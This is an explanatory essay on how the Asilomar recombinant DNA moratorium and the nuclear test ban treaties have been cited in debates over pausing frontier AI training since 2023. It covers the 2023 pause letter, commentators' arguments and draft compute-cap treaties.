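# How the Asilomar and nuclear test ban comparisons have been used in AI pause debates since 2023

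## The recombinant DNA moratorium, the nuclear test bans and the idea of an AI pause

An AI pause is a proposed stop to a defined part of AI development, usually the training of the most powerful new models, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when a group of researchers and executives published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. Since then, both supporters and opponents of a pause have often drawn on two historical episodes. One is the moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms), which began in July 1974 and was replaced by safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The other is the series of treaties that limited nuclear test explosions from 1963 on.

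Supporters of a pause point out that in both episodes people with strong reasons to go ahead agreed to hold back. Opponents reply that AI is too different from the biology of 1974 or the nuclear weapons of 1963 for the lesson to apply. Much of this dispute depends on details that brief mentions leave out, especially how much each halt covered. The biologists and the nuclear powers each stopped only some of the work in their field.

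### The moratorium of 1974–75

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Berkeley organisation that works on risks from AI), traces the moratorium back to 1972, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a monkey virus linked to cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. The natural next step was to put the joined DNA back into *E. coli*, but another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns, and Berg dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues and friends. A year later, at a research conference on nucleic acids, Herbert Boyer described a far easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms. The participants were both excited and worried, and they voted to write to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy responded by forming a committee chaired by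 Berg.

The committee's answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Its eleven signers included David Baltimore, Boyer, Stanley Cohen and James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was building new plasmids (small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that might carry antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins into strains that lacked them, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways unknown in nature. Type 2 was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to any DNA that copies itself in the same way. For experiments joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the signers asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully.

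Later accounts tend to overstate the scope of the Berg committee's 1974 letter. Grace counts three types of delayed experiment, but the letter asked scientists to delay two and only warned about a third. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes a request for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research as such, which is much broader than what the committee wrote. People who cite 1974 as a case of scientists halting a technology are citing this broader version.

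The signers set no end date. They asked for deferral until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to run hazard experiments and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting of scientists early in the coming year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or might never happen. None of these requests had legal force, and many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine and Grace agree that everyone observed the moratorium.

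The meeting took place at Asilomar on 24–27 February 1975. Estimates of attendance range from about 140 people in total to 150 scientists plus lawyers and others, the National Library of Medicine's figure; Grace also lists reporters and government officials. The participants had to decide whether to end the "pause" (their word) and, if so, how to continue the work with the least risk to laboratory staff, the public, and animals and plants. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should proceed, behind barriers whose strength matched the estimated risk of each experiment.

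The organisers set out four levels of containment. Minimal-risk work followed the rules of an ordinary clinical laboratory, such as wearing lab coats and not eating or smoking. Low-risk work added a ban on mouth pipetting, restricted access, and safety cabinets for procedures that throw droplets into the air. Moderate-risk work required gloves, laboratories under negative pressure, and host organisms with an "appreciably impaired capacity to multiply outside of the laboratory". High-risk work required air locks, a change of clothes and a shower, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, and hosts that researchers had rigorously tested for confinement. The organisers then assigned experiments to these levels. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature could go ahead at minimal risk, while cloning random fragments of DNA from warm-blooded animals needed moderate containment and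 weakened hosts. They described the assignments as interim, to be raised or lowered as knowledge grew.

The weakened hosts mattered most. Participants realised at the meeting that biologists could engineer bacteria and viruses unable to survive in the wild, and they thought this could make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Without that prospect, they probably could not have let so much of the work resume so soon.

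The Asilomar organisers still listed experiments that nobody should do with the hosts and facilities then available: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture able to make products harmful to people, animals or plants. The list went further than the letter in one respect, because it covered the scale of an experiment as well as its kind. The seven-month moratorium therefore ended in graded rules that included a narrower prohibition.

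Watson had signed the 1974 letter but soon turned firmly against it. According to Grace, he, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' document at the end of the conference.

In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations and made compliance a condition of its grants. Researchers whom the NIH did not fund followed the rules voluntarily. The NIH loosened the guidelines over the following years as evidence came in, and Grace found that by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA work. (The Asilomar AI Principles, which come up often in the same debates, are something else: a list of principles for AI that a different group drew up at the same conference site in 2017.)

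### The three test bans

The nuclear powers first sought a complete test ban but could not agree on one. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a short history from the Federation of American Scientists, dates the first proposal to stop tests to 1955 and the first major negotiations, among the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, to 1958. The negotiations failed because the Soviet government would not accept the verification procedures that the other two thought necessary to detect cheating.

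In 1963 the same three governments settled for a partial ban. The treaty they signed in Moscow on 5 August, reproduced in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests of any size, provided they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state conducting them. The treaty took effect on 10 October 1963 and has no end date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. In the preamble the three governments said they were seeking an end to all tests "for all time".

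A comprehensive test ban did not follow for decades. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a participant in the later Moscow talks recalls that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China tested intensively underground, as India and Pakistan did later. This is awkward for both sides of the AI pause debate, because the 1963 treaty stopped its parties from testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but testing continued underground, where the treaty allowed it.

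The second treaty limited the size of tests. In July 1974, the month of the Berg letter, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both had run many larger tests in the 1960s, so the limit restricted them, but smaller underground tests remained lawful. Two features of the treaty are relevant to any attempt to regulate by threshold. Because nobody can predict a yield exactly, the negotiators agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The treaty also excluded explosions for peaceful purposes, such as large engineering projects, but a companion treaty put the same 150-kiloton limit on those. The reason, according to a 1976 White House paper, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground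 Nuclear Weapon Tests*, was that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a peaceful nuclear device and that of a weapon.

Neither government ratified the two treaties for many years. In 1976 each announced separately that it would observe the limit pending ratification. The treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990, after the two governments had negotiated stricter verification, including on-site inspection for tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons.

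The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has the plainest terms. In Article I, as printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each party gives up weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", in every environment and at any yield. Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for the treaty, says in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. On that reading, laboratory experiments that never reach such a reaction are lawful. Building, keeping and deploying weapons are also lawful, because Article I does not cover them.

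The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty years. It takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states, those with nuclear weapons or the potential to make them, has ratified it. By September 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian daily Kommersant, gives Moscow's motive as matching the status of the United States, where the first Trump administration had said it would not seek ratification. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. Because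 the treaty is not in force, its monitoring network operates provisionally and without the short-notice inspections the treaty provides for.

Governments have nonetheless mostly behaved as if they were bound. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told the UN General Assembly that the world has seen more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 and fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017. Kimball counts the treaty among the most successful nonproliferation agreements of the nuclear age. But the two states with the largest arsenals had stopped testing before anyone signed it, the Soviet Union in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The treaty may have done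 much to keep them from resuming.

The informal ban is also under more strain than it has been for years. In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied that the United States had plans to resume, and by late September 2026 it had not done so. The United States has accused China and Russia of very low-yield tests. Both deny this, and nobody has independently confirmed it. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) quotes Russia's representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency as saying in mid-November 2026 that Russia would have to respond proportionately to any new test by another state, and that ruling out a resumption would be too optimistic.

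### What an AI pause would stop

Most pause proposals focus on the training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. A developer with 20,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would complete about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day. A compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP in a single run, and a cap of 10^26 would end this developer's run after about 58 days.

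A pause in this sense stops new training runs above the line, and so stops the next generation of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and hospitals, programmers and schools could keep using them. Developers could train smaller models, and researchers could study existing ones, including how dangerous they are. A slowdown is a weaker measure that allows the next generation, but later or in smaller steps.

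A limit on training computation is closest in form to the 1974 test ban, because both rest on a number. For the recombinant DNA moratorium, Berg's committee instead described kinds of experiment by what went into the bacterium, and left each biologist to judge whether a plan fit the description. A numerical limit is easier to state and to dispute in public. But kilotons measured fairly directly what the negotiators wanted to limit, the explosive force of newly tested warheads, while FLOP is a proxy for what pause supporters care about, a model's capabilities. Those also depend on the data and the training method, so a better method can get more capability out of the same computation. The 2023 letter drew its line at a named model, GPT-4, instead of a number. That line refers to capability directly, but nobody can be sure before a training run whether the new model will be more powerful than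 an existing one.

Drafters would also face a version of the peaceful explosions problem. Developers keep training a model after its main run, for instance by rewarding it for solving tasks, and some of its later gains come from that stage. A cap that counted only the main run would still allow this later training, as the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. A cap that counted all the computation ever spent on a model would cover it, but would require more intrusive checks on what companies do with models they already own. Proposals also differ on how a pause would end, as the precedents do. Berg's committee named conditions and asked for a meeting, the treaties run indefinitely with a right to leave, and the 2023 letter called for a minimum number of months.

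### Three jobs a precedent can do

People who cite Asilomar or the test bans in arguments about AI may be trying to show that restraint is possible, find a design to copy, or predict how a pause would turn out, and they seldom say which. Each use needs different evidence, and an objection that defeats one can be irrelevant to another.

The precedents seem easiest to use as evidence that restraint is possible. If an opponent claims that nobody ever stops a promising technology, one real case refutes the claim, however little it resembles AI, and the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75 is such a case. Careful opponents make a narrower claim, for example that nobody stops when a military rival might carry on. Only a precedent with the same obstacle can answer that. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is one, since Washington and Moscow each accepted a limit on their own warhead tests during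 an arms race, but the biologists' moratorium is not.

Grace makes this narrower kind of argument in her study. She listed six features that seemed to make preparations for AI risk unpromising, including that the danger is novel, that few eminent scientists worry about it and that it is complicated to assess, and asked whether any successful effort had shared them. Asilomar shared some. She judged that the risks of recombinant DNA were at least as hard to evaluate as those of AI, and that most of the precautions were useless unless the danger was real, with laboratory safety the main exception. She thought the biologists' problem was easier in terms of novelty, because familiar precautions such as gloves and quarantine still apply to a new germ. The biologists also had more support from leading scientists in their own field than AI safety had in 2015, when she was writing, so that comparison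 needs updating for any later date.

Borrowing from the design of these agreements is different, because a drafter can take one part and leave the rest. For example, a drafter could borrow Asilomar's matching of safeguards to estimated risk, or the 1974 test ban treaty's allowance for slight, unintended breaches. The 1996 test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, so any one of them can block it. The drafters of an AI treaty can learn from that failure without claiming that AI resembles a bomb in any way, but they would still need to show that any part they borrow would work for AI.

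Prediction is the most demanding use of these comparisons. Arguing that an AI pause would end in sensible rules within a year because the moratorium did, or that developers would shift to whatever a cap still allowed because nuclear testing moved underground, assumes that the same causes are at work. Two episodes are little evidence for that, and these two developed differently. In 1975 the Asilomar participants let most of the work resume because a technical remedy was in prospect. Between 1963 and 1996 governments tightened the limits on nuclear testing in stages, and the two largest testers had stopped testing before they signed the full ban.

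The weakened bacteria of 1975 show how a difference between recombinant DNA and AI can undermine two of the three uses of the comparison but not the third. A crippled strain of *E. coli* dies outside the laboratory. If no one can build a frontier model that would certainly be harmless outside the laboratory, then the four containment levels are a poor design to copy, at least in their upper half, which relied on such strains. The prediction that a pause would be over in seven months also loses its main support. But the difference does not show that researchers cannot hold back, because the biologists had already stopped, on the strength of a letter, seven months before the Asilomar meeting agreed that such strains would allow work to resume.

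## The March 2023 pause letter and its appeal to Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, published the 2023 letter. The letter is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest language model. Newspapers covered it on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

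The institute argued from the 1975 Asilomar conference on 31 March, in a page of questions and answers separate from the letter. The letter's second sentence contains the word "Asilomar", which a quick reader could mistake for the same argument.

### What the letter says about history

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The signatories want the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they want governments to impose it if the laboratories cannot arrange it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts are to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance. The signatories add that they do not mean a pause on AI development in general. That qualification soon got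 lost, as the limits of the 1974 letter had. Fortune's first-day report described a moratorium on "the development of advanced A.I. systems", which covers much more than training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The letter's second sentence cites the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in January 2017. The principle it uses holds that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and that people should plan for it with matching care. That principle does not mention stopping anything. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* reports that the organisers of the 2017 meeting deliberately chose the venue because geneticists had met there in 1975. The letter does not describe that earlier meeting, though it will remind readers who know the history.

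The signatories make their only historical argument in the last paragraph, where they write that "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society" and "We can do so here." A footnote gives four examples without dates or details: human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that give a virus or other organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily) and eugenics.

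This is an odd list to support a six-month pause. Eugenics was a doctrine and a set of policies more than a technology, and its opponents wanted to end it for good. Germline modification is a better fit. *Trust in Science*, a study of the ban on editing the human germline, traces the same sequence in the germline and Asilomar cases: informal worries among colleagues, a published call to stop certain uses, then a larger conference to work out what to do. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that Berg helped to organise a 2015 meeting on germline editing in the style of the 1975 conference. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui went ahead and edited human embryos. The footnote leaves this out, although germline modification is its closest example to the recombinant DNA moratorium.

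The signatories rely much more on the laboratories' own words than on history. They quote an OpenAI statement saying that it may "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast their computation grows. "We agree," they reply. "That point is now." They need no precedent for this argument because OpenAI had already conceded that such measures might become important.

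Neither the letter nor the later questions and answers cites a nuclear test ban. The closest comparison is in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* of 31 March, where Akhil (2023) retold the story of the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which Manhattan Project physicists urged the United States in June and July 1945 not to use atomic bombs to force Japan's surrender. The United States dropped two that August. Akhil then asked how likely AI laboratories were to pause, given the commercial and geopolitical pressure on them. The institute thus offered its supporters this nuclear example of scientists failing to secure restraint on the same day as a biological example of scientists succeeding.

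### The FAQ's account of 1975, checked against the record

The comparison with the biology conference at Asilomar appears in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute's staff wrote the answers and warned at the top that they did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so the thousands of people who signed the letter did not endorse the comparison by signing.

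One of the questions is "Have we really done something like this before?" The institute's answer begins, "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA." The institute writes that "in the 60's and 70's" scientists had halted recombinant DNA experiments because of potential hazards. It says the conference let leading scientists and government experts "prohibit certain experiments" and design safety rules, and that huge progress in biotechnology followed. The institute concludes that stepping back can build trust between scientists and society and "subsequently accelerate progress".

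If the 1960s date refers to the halt, it is several years too early. Berg's group first joined DNA from different organisms in 1972, and the moratorium began in July 1974. The 1960s are part of the background, though, because researchers had by then made working viral DNA and RNA in the test tube, and the National Library of Medicine describes public and scientific worry about where that might lead.

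A more important slip is that the answer gives the Asilomar conference as its example of a pause, when the conference is where the biologists decided how to end one. The institute does say that scientists "had halted" work beforehand, so the order of events is correct. But the answer never mentions the Berg committee's 1974 letter, which is the document that resembles the 2023 letter.

The phrase "halted experiments using recombinant DNA technology" is also a common exaggeration of what stopped. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* announced the deferral of only two types of experiment. Time's *Doomsday*, a 1970s account of the affair, was more exact than the institute, describing a temporary ban on the experiments that the committee thought most dangerous. The accurate version would have been a better precedent for an institute trying to justify a stop to one kind of training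 run, since researchers halted part of a field and carried on with the rest.

The institute is half right about prohibition. The organisers' summary of the conference did list experiments that nobody should yet attempt, and Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, an essay on a biotechnology company's blog, also counts "a moratorium on some experiments" among the results. But the participants could only make recommendations, which gained force later, when the NIH attached guidelines to its grants. The main effect of the meeting was to loosen restrictions by letting most of the deferred work resume behind safeguards, so the FAQ is misleading when it suggests that the scientists met to forbid research.

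The phrase "government experts" is loose but defensible, because the conference received money from the NIH and the National Science Foundation, and one of its organisers, Maxine Singer, worked at the National Cancer Institute. But the scientists who attended decided the content of the guidelines. Michael Rogers, a journalist who covered the meeting, recalled an implicit fear that Congress would write far heavier rules if the researchers did not write their own (Rogers (2023), *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*). This makes Asilomar an awkward precedent for half of what the institute wanted. Its letter asks for new regulatory authorities, liability for harm caused by AI and, if necessary, a moratorium imposed by governments, whereas scientists have counted the avoidance of strict regulation among Asilomar's successes.

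The claim about progress is the hardest to check, because nobody can know whether biotechnology would have grown more slowly without the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine says the moratorium "slowed progress briefly" and that a standard set of rules then helped the work to move forward safely. Berg thought the technology's eventual success may owe much to this early caution, though he was the moratorium's chief organiser. The record does support the narrower claim that a short, partial halt did not prevent biotechnology from becoming a thriving industry.

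Public trust took longer to develop than the institute implies. Protesters marched against recombinant DNA research in San Francisco and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose mayor warned of "monsters", and legislators at every level of government proposed controls. According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, the controversy consumed Berg so much in 1977 that he hardly had time for research. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". None of the proposed controls became law, and the National Library of Medicine credits the scientists' efforts with doing much to calm the public. The biologists set off several years of public alarm by publishing their worries, but their visible caution may have helped end it.

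The institute could have avoided most of these errors by consulting work from its own circle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published Grace's long case study of the conference eight years earlier, and its executive director, Nate Soares, was a prominent signatory of the letter.

### The two requests side by side

The better comparison is between the two letters, since both asked researchers to stop before anyone had agreed what rules should follow.

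| | Berg committee, July 1974 | Future of Life Institute, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Two types of experiment, described by the DNA involved | All training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| For how long | Until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them; in practice about seven months | At least six months |
| Who wrote the request | Biologists in the field, on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences | Staff of a campaign group, after consulting AI researchers and heads of other non-profits |
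| Who would have to stop | The signers themselves and colleagues doing similar work | A very small number of companies |
| What comes next | An international meeting early in 1975 and an NIH committee | Joint work by laboratories and experts, with no host, place or date |
| If people refuse | No provision | Governments impose a moratorium |

The 1974 moratorium lasted seven months and the letter proposed a pause of six, but the similarity is a coincidence. The moratorium's length depended on the date of the Asilomar meeting, which happened to fall in February. The institute chose six months, and its explanations of that choice are in tension. In its FAQ, it told readers who feared that other countries would catch up that six months was too short for that. In the answer just before, it had conceded that the coordination it hoped for "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause long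 enough to finish that work would have lasted beyond the six months covered by the reassurance about competitors.

The standard for resuming work was also much stricter in 2023. Berg's committee wanted the hazards "better evaluated" or a way to stop the molecules spreading, and the Asilomar participants then accepted barriers in proportion to estimated risk. The letter's signatories wanted protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, they cited the OECD AI Principles, international guidelines that set a less strict standard, under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". The biologists of 1975 could not have met the letter's standard because they had very little experimental evidence about the dangers either way, and adopting it would probably have meant prolonging the moratorium.

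Both requests were narrow, but the 1974 committee selected experiments by the harm they might do, such as spreading antibiotic resistance, while the institute selected training runs by the power of the resulting model, regardless of its intended use. A biologist who gave up one of the listed experiments could still work on other recombinant DNA projects. Asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute's staff suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold of computation, which most researchers accepted as a good proxy for power. However, OpenAI had declined to publish details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition and safety, so a rival laboratory that wanted to comply could not have looked up how much computation GPT-4 had used.

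The largest difference is who was making a sacrifice. Berg's committee asked other scientists to "join with the members of this committee" in holding off. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the practical method for cloning DNA, decided together to add their names. The committee also knew directly what other laboratories were planning. Time reported that laboratories were writing to ask for plasmids and that some planned the tumour-virus experiment Berg had dropped, and Berg recalled being "really shocked."

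The institute did not do the work it wanted to stop, but some of the signatories worked in AI. Its staff drafted the letter after consulting Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The other signatories saw the text only when asked to sign it. They included the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, and at least two researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The institute's list of prominent signatories included nobody who ran OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Most signatories had no training run to cancel, so signing required no sacrifice from them and did not commit anyone who had one.

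By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures on the pause letter, compared with eleven on the 1974 letter. But Cohen and Boyer's signatures showed that the people with the most to gain from cloning DNA had agreed to wait. That carried more weight with others who wanted to clone DNA than thousands of outside signatures could carry with an AI company.

Finally, Berg's committee could refer the problem to the NIH and to the international meeting it had asked for. The institute asked for a joint effort but named no one to convene it. Its fallback was a moratorium imposed by governments, which no government had offered.

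### How commentators used the parallel in 2023

Rogers was probably the first person who had been at Asilomar to publish a detailed comparison of the two letters, in the Los Angeles Times on 25 June 2023. He opened by describing the 1974 letter as a first in the history of science that had now happened again. The main similarity he saw was that researchers had raised a fairly specific concern each time, and the public soon attached a range of political, social and spiritual worries to it. For recombinant DNA, these included a virus built to kill one racial group and intelligence enhancement that only the rich could afford. For AI, they ranged from total surveillance to mass unemployment.

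That likeness is weaker than it looks, because the 2023 letter was broad from the start. Its signatories had already asked about propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and being replaced by nonhuman minds, so the public had little left to add. Rogers also quotes the letter as warning of an "AI extinction event", but the phrase does not appear in it. The signatories came close to this when they wrote of losing control of civilisation and of machines that might replace people, but the extinction wording comes from other statements.

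Rogers thought the AI problem was harder in several respects. Hundreds of private companies, which are harder to regulate than universities, do much of the research. Existing laws cover some of the fears, and politicians rather than scientists would probably write the new rules. Even so, he thought there would probably be time to think about AI too, because genetics had turned out to be far more complicated than anyone expected in the 1970s and no genetic engineering disaster had followed.

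This last step uses the precedent to make a forecast, which depends on an extra premise. Rogers argued that an AI could cause human extinction only if it became conscious, and that consciousness would prove as intricate as the genome. The letter's signatories had made no such claim. They worried about systems that their makers cannot "understand, predict, or reliably control", and a system can fit that description without being conscious. Without Rogers's premise, the slow progress in understanding the genome is little guide to how long anyone has to prepare for AI.

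Quartz was more enthusiastic, holding up the biotechnology that grew after Asilomar as a model for AI. The geneticists had sorted experiments by risk and assigned safeguards to each, whereas the 2017 meeting of AI researchers had produced only principles. Quartz argued that the AI industry needed to agree on which kinds of research are hazardous and how to limit them. It thus treated Asilomar as a design to copy, which the institute's FAQ had not done. Quartz also reported Berg's recollection that scientists at the conference readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. It named the same obstacle as Rogers, that most recombinant DNA researchers had worked in public institutions while most AI researchers work for companies.

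Blue and Hogan rejected the parallel altogether in a 2024 journal article. They treat the 2017 conference, the principles and the pause letter as a single attempt to reuse the Asilomar model, and point out that the order is reversed. In the 1970s the moratorium came first, to give experts time to meet and write rules. The institute held its meeting and published its principles in 2017, then called for a moratorium in 2023. Blue and Hogan are right about the sequence, but the institute would answer that the principles had not worked. It wrote in its letter that the planning the principles called for "is not happening".

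Many of Asilomar's original organisers reportedly met again about 25 years later to discuss whether its model still applied to new technologies, and the participants agreed that it did not. Views on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves, and assurances about containment had not satisfied people who objected to genetically modified food on other grounds.

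Blue and Hogan's deeper objection is that Asilomar was undemocratic. A small invited group decided which risks counted, and the public was left to accept its answer. They see the same attitude in the letter's wish to "give society a chance to adapt", which suggests to them that the public's only role is to adjust. This is a fair criticism of the 1975 conference as a model for making rules, but it applies less well to the 2023 letter. They describe the letter as assuming that industry would take the lead, but its signatories demanded outside auditors, new public regulators and a government moratorium if the companies would not act. These demands departed from the Asilomar model in the direction its critics wanted.

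Others who criticised the letter in its first weeks did not discuss the Asilomar precedent. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the linguist Emily Bender and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised the outlook behind the letter. American Affairs' *Common Sense on AI* (2023) described opponents who argued that a halt based on unproven fears would set a very poor precedent for science. Watson had made a similar complaint about the 1974 moratorium, and the comparison could have supported their argument. The supporters' comparison with Asilomar continued to circulate. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* later called the recombinant DNA dispute a useful precedent for regulating AI, but it placed the technology in the 1950s and 60s, a larger error than the FAQ's.

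### What the laboratories did

No leading laboratory agreed to the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, but Altman said it was not and would not do so "for some time". His statement fell short of the public, verifiable and shared pause the institute had asked for, because OpenAI could change its plans at any time and no other company could check.

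A year later Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote that companies had instead invested heavily in infrastructure for training ever larger systems. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, started his own AI company within months of signing. Doing so did not itself break the letter's terms, which called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but it did little to persuade other companies that the signatories would hold back.

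The institute's staff had expected a different reaction. They wrote in the FAQ that they believed the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. If they were right, each company was waiting for the others, and the letter gave none of them a reason to stop first. In 1974, the scientists with the most advanced method had stopped before that year's letter reached the journal.

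## Pause campaigners and draft treaties that borrow from the nuclear test bans

The March 2023 letter asked AI companies to pause, and none did. Over the next two years, some pause advocates wrote draft treaties for governments instead, built around a limit on FLOP. The recombinant DNA moratorium was of little use as a template because it had no member states, inspectors or legal force. The drafters turned to arms control, and by late 2025 they were citing the nuclear test bans by name.

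### From the letter to a compute cap

In November 2023, Andrea Miotti, who worked at Conjecture, one of the small AI companies whose heads had signed the letter, published a full draft treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would require each state to prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. Developers of systems between the two thresholds would have to show safeguards such as outside audits and estimates of the chance of disaster. Human-level AI would be illegal however little computation it took. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold, because Miotti expected better algorithms to make dangerous systems possible with fewer operations. An international agency could lift the ban if it found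 compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely.

The limit has the same form as the 150-kiloton limit of 1974, but Miotti named other models: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and another AI treaty proposal from 2023. His article on preventing an AI arms race closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to negotiate in good faith for an end to the nuclear arms race. He took the breadth of the ban from the Chemical Weapons Convention, so states would have to prohibit the possession and use of systems above the limit as well as their development. As written, the ban would probably have outlawed GPT-4, which outside estimates put well above 10^24 FLOP. None of the three test bans goes this far, since they let states keep their existing weapons.

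PauseAI, a group founded in 2023 to campaign for a halt, argues that governments can enforce a pause by controlling computing power. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, it says that governments can track GPUs, the chips used for training, as they track the elements used in nuclear weapons. It also cites polls in which almost 70% of respondents supported a pause. It argues that a treaty must be global because countries and companies will not risk their competitive position by stopping for long while others continue. The Future of Life Institute made much the same argument about laboratories in 2023, and PauseAI extends it to states.

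The comparison with uranium suggests that governments could track the chips, but it gives them no reason to want to. Polls showing support for a pause give them some reason, although respondents who favour a pause in the abstract have not been asked to weigh it against a rival country's progress. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a pause which delays AI development by a few years is worth having even if it later breaks down. The 1963 test ban is a fair precedent for that claim because it was partial and lasted.

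*What exactly would an international AI treaty say?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, calls nuclear weapons the best parallel for a treaty on superintelligence, then asks which nuclear treaty to compare it to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows some states to have nuclear weapons and prohibits others from having them. The test bans limit one activity for every party, and the later arms reduction treaties cut stockpiles. Another post, *AI Breakout Time*, chooses the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal kept Iran far enough from a bomb that other states would have time to catch a violation, and the post proposes a similar margin for AI. It attributes the deal's collapse mostly to politics outside this mechanism, which may be right, but an AI agreement would also face politics.

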